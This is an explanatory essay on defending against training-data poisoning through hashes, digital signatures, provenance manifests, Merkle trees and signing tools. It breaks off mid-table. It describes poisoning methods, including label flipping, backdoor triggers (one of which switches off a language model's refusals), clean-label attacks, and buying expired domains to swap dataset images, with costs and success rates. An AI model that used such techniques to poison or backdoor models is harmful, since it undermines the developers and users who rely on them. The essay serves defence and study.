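# Source authentication and trusted data registries against training-data poisoning

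## Data poisoning and the idea of a trusted source

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. An attacker needs access only to some of the text, images or labels, not to the model or the developer's computers. Developers of large models collect this data from a great many websites, companies and individual contributors. One defence is source authentication, in which the developer accepts data only if a supplier on a list of trusted sources has signed it and nobody has changed it since.

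*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces data poisoning to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. Two years later, others poisoned a spam filter by adding spam emails containing long runs of words from ordinary mail to its training data. The filter then began to block legitimate messages. Models now need far more data than those filters did. The taxonomy cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. Developers collect this text from wherever they can, and nobody can read it all.

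### How a model learns the wrong thing

A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In supervised learning, the developer starts with a set of examples, each pairing an input x with a desired output y, called its label. A training program runs the model f on the inputs and uses a loss function L to measure how far each output f(x) is from y. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average of L(f(x), y) over the whole set, and repeats this until the model is accurate enough. A language model doesn't need separate labels in its main phase of training, because the next word of the text serves as the desired output.

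Ordinarily every example enters that average on the same terms, whoever supplied it. The model's decision rules come from the data, so an attacker who can change the data can change the rules, as NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) points out. (The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued that guidance jointly with other US agencies and with counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.)

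The simplest way to poison training data is to flip labels. *GShield* (2025), a paper on defending models that many parties train together, gives the example of a fish labelled "dog". One such picture has little effect, but with enough of them, the training program can lower the average loss only by moving the model's boundary between the two classes, and the model starts to classify real fish as dogs. Ruining a model's overall accuracy in this way may require mislabelling a large share of the dataset, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the developer can usually see the damage in standard performance tests.

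A false document affects a language model in a similar way. Suppose an attacker publishes an article that gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine. Each time the model trains on the article, it becomes slightly more likely to complete a sentence about that medicine with the wrong dose. The article may be fluent and well formatted, so that only a reader who knows the right dose would notice the error. The European standards body ETSI describes a related experiment on patient records in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021). Researchers added a relatively small number of malicious samples to a dataset used for prescribing an anticoagulant, which substantially changed the dose for more than half of the patients.

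A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. BadNets (2017), the first published attack of this kind, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. If the patch is a white square and the class is "dog", the model learns to recognise animals but also to label images containing a white square as "dog". In a language model the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals.

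Ordinary testing is a poor guard against backdoors because a backdoored model can keep high accuracy on clean inputs. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses this to distinguish backdoor attacks from label flipping, which makes a model worse overall. Inspecting the data may not help either. In a clean-label attack, the poisoner alters only the inputs and leaves every label correct. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, such examples survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. However, clean-label backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned examples than those that change labels.

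ETSI distinguishes between poisoning attacks that change labels, inject new samples or modify existing ones, and notes that these need different levels of access. Anyone who can publish a web page can attempt injection, but changing the labels in a finished dataset requires access to the dataset itself or to the firm that does the labelling.

### From author to developer

For example, a photographer uploads a captioned photograph to a website, which assumes without checking that the account belongs to the person named and that the caption fits the picture. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, copies the page. A curator (whoever assembles the dataset) then searches the archive for image addresses and the text attached to them.

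*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes this step for large image-and-text datasets. The curator extracts each image's address and caption, ignoring the page it appeared on, then downloads and filters the images and publishes the list of addresses and captions without them. Every later user has to download the images again from whoever controls each address that day, and the owner may have replaced the picture since the curator downloaded it. Each user therefore has to trust the site owners again, as the curator did.

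If the captions are not good enough, the data goes next to a labelling firm. The client trusts the firm's workers to label honestly and to return the data otherwise unchanged. ETSI regards this processing stage as the greatest opportunity for harmful changes because the work requires people to handle the raw data and labels, and it sees added risk where a subcontractor handles data for several companies. The finished dataset then goes to a hosting hub such as Hugging Face, where people publish datasets and models. The hub trusts that whoever logs in with the publisher's account is the publisher. The developer trusts the hub to deliver the file as the publisher uploaded it, and indirectly trusts everyone who handled the data earlier.

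Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, sort these parties into data creators, hosts, aggregators and users. When one organisation photographs, labels and hosts its own collection, it fills the first three roles and the origin of the data is clear. With web-scale data, different parties fill these roles, and the creators and hosts may not know that their material is in a dataset. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on signatures, because creators and hosts who do not know they are supplying data will not sign it.

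*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), which maps how personal information travels through web-scraped datasets, depicts the dataset curator as a funnel between many sites and an enormous number of downstream users. An error or attack at the curator therefore reaches all of those users. Developers also pay or invite large numbers of people to write sample answers and rank a model's outputs in the later stages of training, and Vassilev and colleagues count these contributions as another target for poisoning.

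### Hashes, keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and computes a fixed-length string, called a hash, that serves as a fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing a single letter or pixel in the file gives a different hash. NIST expects the hash functions it approves to make it computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a hash specified in advance, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. A developer who knows the correct hash of a dataset can therefore check a received copy by computing its hash and comparing the two.

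The developer still has to get the correct hash from somewhere. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) write that training data is widely copied but weakly authenticated, with "rarely more than an MD5 hash on a website". Researchers have long been able to construct two files with the same MD5 hash. I think many security engineers would agree that the website is the bigger weakness, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash posted beside it.

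Digital signatures deal with that problem. The supplier generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. As NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* sets out, the signer uses the secret key (NIST's term is "private key") to generate a signature, and anyone can use the public key to verify it. In outline, for a dataset D with hash H(D):

- The supplier computes s = Sign(secret key, H(D)) and sends D and s.
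- The developer hashes the copy that arrived and runs Verify(public key, H(D), s), which succeeds only if the signature matches both that hash and that key.

An intruder who changes the data cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version without the secret key. The developer can therefore confirm that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file. Linking the key to a named company takes a further step, usually a certificate from a body that has checked the company's identity.

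A signature covers one file at one moment and does not record a dataset's history. Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to it. Stokes and colleagues represent it as a graph in which each dataset or model points back to what it was made from, so that a developer can trace a finished model to its original sources. Sheh and Geappen compare this to batch numbers on food, which let a manufacturer trace a contaminated product to an ingredient and let the ingredient's supplier warn everyone else who bought from the same batch. The NSA guidance recommends that the original version carry a signature and that whoever revises it sign the revision. Suppliers can put provenance information in a manifest, a signed record of a dataset's hashes and origins, and can use a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes, to let others check one part of a large dataset without the rest.

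### Four questions about a dataset

Discussions of "verified" or "trusted" data tend to conflate four separate questions: whether the data has changed, who vouches for it, whether that party is acceptable, and whether the content is sound.

Suppose a hospital group sells a developer a set of labelled X-rays. The developer hashes the download and compares the result with the hash the group supplied, which shows whether the files have changed since the group computed it. A valid signature shows the same thing and also ties the files to the group's key. Neither check shows whether the developer should buy X-rays from this group. The developer needs a trusted-source list for that, which names the suppliers it may accept data from, and somebody has to decide who goes on it.

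Whether to trust a source depends on how the data will be used. Sheh and Geappen observe that a dataset with unknown creators may be an acceptable risk for teaching a model ordinary language but unsuitable for teaching it specialised terms. The NSA doubts that anyone can draw up a good list of trusted domains for the open web. It calls judgements about which domains to trust ad hoc and insufficient, and suggests, for instance, accepting an image and caption only when the pair appears on many different websites.

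Now suppose that someone changed the diagnosis on two hundred X-rays before the hospital exported the files. The hash matches because the hospital computed it after the change. The signature is valid and the hospital is on the list, so the mislabelled X-rays pass all three checks.

| | Hash | Signature | Trusted-source list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the data changed? | Yes, if the reference hash is genuine | Yes | No |
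| Who vouches for it? | No | Yes | No |
| Is that party acceptable? | No | No | Yes |
| Is the content sound? | No | No | No |

*"Yes" means that the check can answer the question.*

Provenance records do not establish whether data is correct. The NSA recommends content credentials, signed metadata about who made or edited a media file, but warns that users cannot determine from this metadata alone whether the content is true. A supplier can go further and issue an attestation, a signed statement about how, where or by whom the data was produced. The developer then knows exactly who made the statement, but still needs evidence about the data to judge whether the statement is correct. Developers look for such evidence with filters and statistical tests, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned samples in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

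Some of the literature makes stronger claims for authentication. Stokes and colleagues present cryptographic hashing and provenance as a way to prevent data poisoning, and write that once the hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". This is true if integrity means that nothing has changed since signing. But their threat model includes insiders who alter training data, and the claim holds against an insider only if they alter the data after it is signed and cannot sign it again.

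### Who the attackers are

The easiest attacker to stop is one who tampers with data in transit or in storage but cannot sign it. The attacker might intercept a download, or break into a server and edit the files. Checking the data against a signature, or a hash from a reliable source, reveals the change. Tampering can also happen in the developer's own storage, and NSA tells organisations to protect data against insiders and intruders from the moment they take it in.

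An impostor offers data under someone else's name. Sheh and Geappen describe attackers who take the place of the original creator by re-registering an expired web domain or an abandoned social media account. A developer who checks only the address will accept the impostor's data. Requiring a signature from the original owner's key prevents this, because the impostor controls the address but doesn't have the key.

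A known malicious source, meaning one already identified as hostile, may sign its data under its own name, which helps the developer recognise and block it. The source can evade the block by returning under a new name. A list of approved suppliers handles this better than a list of banned ones, because a new supplier is excluded until the developer approves it.

The remaining threat is an attacker who controls a legitimate supplier. The developer has good reason to list the supplier, and its data arrives with the right signature. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, observes that training relies on the assumption that its sources are legitimate and stable, and calls for ways to detect when supposedly authoritative sources have been taken over. An attacker who steals the supplier's secret key can sign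 any file as the supplier, from any computer. One who breaks into the supplier's systems, perhaps starting with only a phishing email, can alter the data before the supplier signs it as usual. An insider already has permission to edit the files.

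## How a dataset is signed and checked

Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft proposed using hashing and provenance to prevent poisoning, and built a system called VAMP to do it. VAMP extends AMP, an earlier system for authenticating photographs and video from news publishers such as the BBC. The extension required little new design. A dataset's manifest has the same fields as a video's, with "MediaID" renamed "ObjectID".

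### VAMP step by step

Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example publishes its labelled X-rays through VAMP.

1. The group computes hashes of the images and labels, using SHA-256 or the longer SHA-512.
2. It writes a manifest containing those hashes, an identifier for the dataset, the address of the master copy and the identifiers of the manifests of any datasets it came from.
3. It signs the manifest with its secret key, for which it holds a certificate.
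4. It uploads the manifest to VAMP's database, and the service writes the manifest, or a hash of it, to a public ledger.
5. The developer downloads the X-rays and the manifest, verifies the signature with the group's public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest.
6. If everything matches, the developer trains the model, then signs a manifest for the finished model so that its users can run the same check.

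The group signs only the manifest, which is tiny compared with the X-rays. That is enough because the manifest contains the X-rays' hashes. The developer also checks manifests for the training code and software packages, each of which may have a different signer.

The ledger adds a trustworthy record of the order in which publishers posted their manifests. A signature alone is weak evidence of when someone signed, because the signer's clock may be wrong or deliberately misset. The ledger also issues a receipt, which lets a developer confirm an entry without querying the ledger.

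Stokes and colleagues assume that every computer's operating system, the VAMP service and its database, the software tools, the ledger, the certificate authorities and the hash algorithms are all secure. They call this reasonable because they designed VAMP with security as the primary consideration. That argument is fair for the parts that Microsoft runs but much weaker for the hospital's own computers, and they concede that some machine-learning systems don't have security built in from the ground up.

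VAMP's developers implemented it as a web service and tried it with Microsoft's machine-learning library, but they report no experiment in which someone poisons a dataset and the system catches it. The case for VAMP therefore rests on the known properties of hashes and signatures. Those properties are strong, so testing whether VAMP catches a flipped label would probably have added little. A test of how real suppliers handle their keys and files would have been more informative.

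### One hash or many

For a small dataset, the supplier can compute one hash over the whole file. The developer then has to read the entire file to check that it is intact, and a mismatch doesn't show where the file changed.

For a large dataset, VAMP can divide the file into chunks of equal length and list each chunk's hash, in order, in the manifest. Several processors can then check different chunks at once. The developer can also check each chunk as it arrives, which matters when the data streams in during training and the developer has no complete copy on disk. The supplier must still finish the dataset before signing the manifest, so a feed that never ends would need a new signed manifest at intervals.

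The third method checks the data one minibatch at a time. A minibatch is the small group of examples that a training program usually processes before each adjustment to the parameters. In a text file, 64 examples may take up any number of bytes, so chunks of equal length would not line up with the minibatches. VAMP therefore allows chunks of varying length, each holding one minibatch. The developer can recheck every minibatch on every pass through the data, and so detect changes that an intruder makes in the developer's own storage after the first check.

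Developers usually find the best minibatch size by trial and error, so the supplier has to compute hashes for every size they might choose. A dataset of 64,000 examples needs 2,000 hashes for minibatches of 32, another 1,000 for minibatches of 64, and another 500 for minibatches of 128. Developers can shuffle the order of the minibatches, but if they move an example from one minibatch to another, neither will match its hash.

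Image and video formats have room for extra metadata, but many datasets are plain text files, and inserting a manifest could break the code that reads them. VAMP therefore uses a detached manifest, a separate file stored beside the dataset or in the cloud. Its name is the dataset's name with ".man" added, so the manifest for training.csv is training.csv.man.

### Four records in a Merkle tree

With a Merkle tree, a supplier can let others check single records and still sign only one short value. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, uses one to protect recordings for a program that identifies vehicles by their sound. Each recording gets a leaf, which is a hash of four things joined end to end (the sign ‖ means "joined to"):

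leaf_i = SHA-256(id_i ‖ y_i ‖ h_i^wav ‖ h_i^feat)

Here id_i is the recording's identifier, y_i is its label, h_i^wav is the hash of the audio file, and h_i^feat is the hash of the spectrogram. The model trains on the spectrogram, which is a picture of the sound.

Take four recordings, labelled car, truck, truck and tram. The supplier computes their leaves L1 to L4, hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the two results together:

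```
               R = H(A ‖ B)
              /            \
     A = H(L1 ‖ L2)    B = H(L3 ‖ L4)
        /     \           /     \
      L1      L2        L3      L4
      car    truck     truck    tram
```

The supplier signs the root, R, at the top of the tree. Suppose an intruder then relabels the third recording as a car. The hashes of the audio and the spectrogram stay the same, but y_3 changes, so L3 becomes L3′. That changes B to B′ = H(L3′ ‖ L4) and R to R′ = H(A ‖ B′). The other three leaves and A stay the same. When the developer rebuilds the tree, the root is R′, which doesn't match the R that the supplier signed. In Dahme's implementation, the trainer makes this comparison before loading any data and aborts on a mismatch.

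The hash in each leaf has to cover the label as well as the audio file. If the supplier hashed only the audio, an intruder could relabel every truck recording without changing the root, and one of Dahme's two attacks is this kind of relabelling.

Checking one record takes far less work than rebuilding the tree. A developer who has the third recording and the signed root needs only two more values, L4 and A. The developer computes L3 from the recording, B from L3 and L4, and R from A and B, then compares R with the signed root. Doubling the dataset adds one level to the tree and one value to the check, so checking a record in a dataset of N records requires about log₂ N values. That is 14 for Dahme's roughly 9,600 recordings and 30 for a billion records. A successful check shows only that this record belongs to the signed dataset. To confirm that the rest of the copy is intact and has no extra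 records, the developer has to rebuild the whole tree.

### Recording what came from what

Few developers train on a dataset exactly as its creator published it. Someone decompresses it, merges it with another or uses it to adapt an existing model. VAMP records these steps in transformation manifests, which point to the manifests of the files the new one came from. A fine-tuned model (one given further training for a particular purpose) has a pointer to the original model, and a model can also have pointers to its training and validation sets.

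The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that maintains the standard behind Content Credentials, has adapted this scheme. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* cites VAMP and calls the files that a pointer refers to "ingredients". The ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The ingredients of a checkpoint, which is a model saved partway through training, are the previous checkpoint and the training data. For a dataset of many files, the publisher can sign one top-level manifest that lists the address and hash of each file.

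A pointer is only a claim by whoever signed the manifest. The developer may have trained on a different dataset, or on only part of the one listed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes provenance, which can establish which datasets were eligible for training, from the separate proof needed to show which batches the developer used.

In practice, most models have no pointer to their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), a licensing audit, counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% named their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model. These figures count ordinary metadata tags, whether or not anyone had signed them.

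### What breaks the chain

Any change to a file changes its hash, whether the change is legitimate or malicious. If the developer crops an image, removes duplicate pages or converts text into tokens, the new hash won't match any that the supplier signed. The simplest remedy is to check the original files before transforming them, but the supplier's signature then doesn't protect the transformed copy, which may be used for months of training.

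Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, move the check as close to training as they can. Their software hashes each image as it reaches the graphics processor that trains the model, just before the program resizes, rotates or crops it. Training programs shuffle examples at random, and a Merkle root depends on the order of the records, so Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash instead. It turns each record's hash into a row of numbers and adds the rows, which gives the same total in any order. Because a single batch may mix examples from many suppliers, the software keeps a running total for each supplier and, after a full pass through the data, checks each total against that supplier's signature.

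Authentication took a modest amount of time in the tests. With 50,000 small images from 16 suppliers, in batches of 32, it took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing data, compared with 41% when an ordinary processor did the hashing. With 40,000 short texts, the figures were 5% and 76%. Increasing the number of suppliers from one to 128 added about 15% to the authentication time. These datasets are small, so the results are a poor guide to how long authentication would take for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

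Adding up hashes detects tampering only after the model has trained on the altered data, because the totals aren't complete until the end of the pass. If an intruder has altered even one image, the developer has to discard the work or return to an earlier checkpoint. An order-independent total also can't detect tampering with the order of the examples, which C2PA counts as another way to poison a model.

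A developer can still check a dataset against its signed lattice hash after removing duplicates. The hash is the sum of the individual records' hashes, so the developer can add up the hashes of the kept and discarded records and confirm that the total matches the one the supplier signed. With a Merkle tree, the developer can keep the short list of hashes that links each remaining record to the signed root. With a single hash for the whole file, the developer must check the file before removing anything.

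Developers commonly tokenise their text once, save the tokens and train from the saved file. The supplier never saw that file, so cannot have signed it. The developer can sign it and add a pointer to the original, but this doesn't prove that the tokens match the supplier's text.

Signatures on models leave an equivalent gap. Many people run quantised models that someone other than the original developer has compressed by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A signature shows who published the compressed file, but a dishonest publisher could validly sign a backdoored one. The only direct way to check the file is to repeat the compression and compare the results bit for bit. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 popular repositories and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to do this from the record alone.

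The obstacle was mostly missing information. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two details that the publishers had left out, including a compiler setting that affects rounding, and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. This is encouraging for datasets. Converting text to tokens usually gives the same output every time, so if a developer records the exact tokeniser and its settings, others should be able to repeat the step. Resizing images involves rounding, so it could have the same problem as compressing models.

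An unsigned stage is more serious, because an attacker can alter the data there without breaking any signature. Dahme rates how exposed each stage in preparing the vehicle recordings is. The label files, the index of spectrograms and the files that divide the data into training and test sets are highly exposed to label flipping. The raw audio and the program that makes the spectrograms are highly exposed to backdoors. Suppose the person who made the recordings signs the audio, but a labelling firm returns the labels in an unsigned spreadsheet. An intruder can edit the spreadsheet without a key, and whoever assembles and signs the finished dataset will unknowingly sign the false labels.

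Dahme's solution is for every stage to sign its output before the next stage uses it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, gives similar advice about models in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). It recommends signing a model as early as possible, so that an insider has less time to alter it between the end of training and its publication.

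### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

VAMP is a research system, but four other kinds of signing tool are available to developers. Most were not designed for training data.

| Tool | Main use | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Models and their supporting files | The format allows them; the known deployments sign models |
| in-toto and SLSA attestations | Statements about how software was built | Possible, by listing dataset hashes |
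| Content Credentials (C2PA) | Images, video and audio | Guidance exists |
| Signed commits on Hugging Face | Changes to models and datasets | Yes, if the publisher chooses to sign |

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that the Open Source Security Foundation released in June 2025, is the closest to VAMP. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists the hash of every file in a bundle and signs the list, which is kept in a separate file. The bundle can contain datasets as well as a model's parameters. As in VAMP, the developer checks the files against the signed list. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, a company certificate or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to login identities.

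OMS is in use, but for models rather than datasets. CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NVIDIA says the signed bundle contains a model's weights, configuration files and tokenisers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's security team built with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype signs models automatically when authors upload them, which matters because few authors will take extra steps to sign. On datasets, OpenSSF says only that sites hosting them "can adopt similar practices".

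Other statements from 2025 treat dataset signing as the next step. Google (2025) listed it among the future goals of its model-signing software, and CoSAI expected the method to extend to datasets "once the software components are in place". In *From Model to Trust*, the project's lead, Maruseac (2025), presented a way to record models and datasets in a single manifest. He hoped developers could eventually use such records to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset before anyone deployed them. That would be useful after a breach, but it depends on developers naming their datasets, which they haven't done for more than nine in ten models on Hugging Face.

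In-toto is a standard format for signed statements about files, and OMS uses it for its list of hashes. SLSA, a set of requirements for building software securely, uses in-toto statements to record how someone built a program. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes doing the same for training. The developer would sign a statement that ties the finished model's hash to the datasets' identifiers, versions and hashes, and to the rules for sampling from them. An automatic gate would then admit, quarantine or block the model according to the evidence. This is a position paper with an evaluation plan but no results yet. According to the paper, SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where data came from, and developers rarely bind claims about training cryptographically to the model.

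Some developers list a model's components in CycloneDX or SPDX, two formats for software inventories. These formats can describe a model's lineage, but Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that they provide no cryptographic way to verify it. A developer who relies on such a list has to sign it by some other means.

Content Credentials are the least suited to most training data. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification defines a manifest as a set of statements about a file, called assertions, bundled into a signed claim. C2PA's guidance on machine learning explains how to attach a manifest to a dataset, but its worked example has only one video in each of the training, test and evaluation sets. C2PA still focuses mainly on media. Its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), for instance, is about helping viewers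 recognise images and video that AI has made or altered. Credentials may help developers whose training photographs already carry them, but web text rarely does.

Of the four tools, only signed commits are already in everyday use on datasets. Hugging Face stores its repositories with git, a program that records each change as a "commit". Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git controls who may upload a change but doesn't authenticate the author named on it, so a user with upload rights can put someone else's name on a commit. A publisher can prevent confusion about authorship by signing commits and uploading the public key to Hugging Face, which then displays a "verified" badge in both dataset and model repositories. Signing is optional, and unsigned commits have no badge.

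Outsiders have had trouble checking these signatures themselves. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the website's own report of whether each signature was valid. A user who asked about this in a forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, was told that the company had discussed the feature but had no date for it. Unless developers get the key from another source, they have to trust Hugging Face's check when they see the badge, and an intruder who controlled the website could display the badge on anything.

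## What hash checks stop: content swapped after collection

Websites rarely sign their images, but a curator can hash an image without the website's help. When a curator publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses and captions, an attacker can later swap the content at those addresses. Hashes can stop this attack. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call it split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later developer see different content at the same address. They worked out the cost of attacking ten real datasets and proposed hashes as a fix.

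### Buying an expired domain

Curators publish lists instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. LAION, the non-profit behind several of the largest image datasets, calls them "simply indexes to the internet" in its *Questions, answered*. It downloaded the pictures to score how well each one matched its caption, then discarded them.

Suppose a small travel site hosts a photograph that the list pairs with the caption "a red fishing boat". The site's owner lets the domain expire, and someone else buys it and puts a different picture at the same address. Developers who download the dataset after that get the new picture with the old caption, while those who downloaded it earlier still have the original photograph.

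The buyer can't edit the caption because it is stored in the curator's list. But the list is public, so an attacker can search it for captions that already contain the right words and buy the domains that host those images.

### Ten datasets and their prices

Carlini and colleagues studied three datasets of faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that it didn't exist. They counted an expired domain as buyable if a registrar, a company that sells domain names, listed it for sale. They left out domains held by squatters, which are often slow and expensive to buy. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control on a given budget.

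| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 | Cryptographic hashes of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | Added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | Added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | No |
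| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | Added after the study |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | Added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | No |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | Already present |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | Already present |

*The buyable shares are lower bounds.*

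An attacker with $10,000 could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, would have cost $60 a year.

Older datasets were generally easier to poison because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.15% of its images for less than $10,000. The curators had taken nearly a year to collect the dataset, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

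To test whether these shares were large enough to matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. They chose images with suitable captions, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The model then misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of trials. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene more than 90% of the time. The 1,000 images would have cost more than the 40,000 available for $60 because an attacker who needs particular captions can't simply choose the cheapest domains.

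The attack also requires people to keep downloading the datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for six months. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this strict standard, they saw more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They answered every image request with "not found", so nobody received an altered picture.

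The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They compared CC3M's images with the originals and found only one domain with more than ten images that had both a new owner and different pictures. It belonged to a squatter who was showing advertisements. The evidence for LAION-400M is weaker. The original images no longer existed, so the researchers compared numerical summaries of their content, then inspected a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with at least one changed image. They could have missed an attacker who made small changes on an obscure domain.

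### One hash per image

The fix that Carlini and colleagues propose adds one column to the list. When the curator collects the image x_i from the i-th address, the curator computes h_i = H(x_i) with a function such as SHA-256 and publishes h_i beside the address and caption. Later, a developer's download tool fetches whatever is at the address, x_i′, and keeps it only if

H(x_i′) = h_i.

To pass the check, the new owner of the travel site would need a different picture with the same hash as the photo of the fishing boat, and nobody knows how to make one. So the tool discards the new picture. The check works even if the photographer and the people who run the travel site have never heard of the dataset, which makes it far easier to introduce than signatures from every website.

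Several of the ten datasets already had hashes, but these gave little protection. LAION had released a version of its largest datasets with a hash of each URL and caption, which stays the same when someone swaps the image. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, but attackers can craft images to fool them. FaceScrub and PubFig had cryptographic hashes of the images but no official download tool. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

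### Adoption since 2023

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include hashes of the images. The researchers added hash checking to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. They also host backup hashes for the datasets for which they still have the original images or something close to them.

The paper describes the new hashes as SHA-256, but LAION (2024) refers to MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, which it computed in March 2023 in response to the research. MD5 is weak, but it still stops the attack described here. Someone who buys a domain after the list is published has to match an existing hash, and there is no practical way to do that even with MD5. An attacker who controlled the address before LAION computed the hashes could exploit the weakness by preparing two images with the same MD5 hash,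 letting LAION hash the harmless one, and then switching to the other.

The date of the hashes may matter more. LAION-5B, which contains LAION's three largest datasets in the table, draws on web pages archived up to September 2022. Since LAION says it discarded its photographs, the hashes probably record what each address served in early 2023. If someone bought a domain and changed its pictures in the meantime, a hash check would accept the replacements.

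LAION later also used its hashes to find links to illegal images. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known illegal images, which LAION compared with its own list without opening any pictures. It removed 2,236 links and reissued the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs. Before then, a developer who checked every download against LAION's hashes would have accepted the illegal images, because they had not changed since collection.

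LAION writes that its hashes ensure no previously unknown images can enter a training set assembled from the links. This is true only if the developer compares the downloaded images' hashes with LAION's. According to the PyPI documentation for *img2dataset* 1.47.0, the tool computes and stores a SHA-256 hash of each raw image, but it compares that hash with the curator's only if the user turns on a separate option, which the documentation suggests for those who want to be "extra safe". There seems to be no public count of how many users turn it on.

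The tool also resizes and re-encodes images by default, so the files it saves no longer match the curator's hashes. A developer who left the option off can still compare the stored hashes with the curator's list later, but can't run the check by hashing the resized files.

CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, has included a SHA-256 hash for each image since its release in April 2023. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes the hash as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". People had downloaded the DataComp lists 2.2 million times by the time of *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, including half a million times in October 2024. Researchers still use DataComp's images. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), Oh, Park and colleagues used an AI model to write new captions for about 325.5 million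 of them.

Some recent projects describe checks that deal with dead links. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of Incidents1M, a dataset of disaster images that also consists of links. Its software confirms that each image has arrived complete. When a download fails, it tries another address from the list, until it has 100,000 images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 pairs from Re-LAION after testing that each address responded. The new owner of an expired domain could pass both checks by serving a complete replacement image from a working address.

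### What the check throws away

A hash check rejects every changed image, and most changes to images on the web are harmless. Websites resize and crop pictures, save them in another format or replace them with sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on CC3M by comparing the images downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses served in 2023:

| CC3M images | Number |
|---|---|
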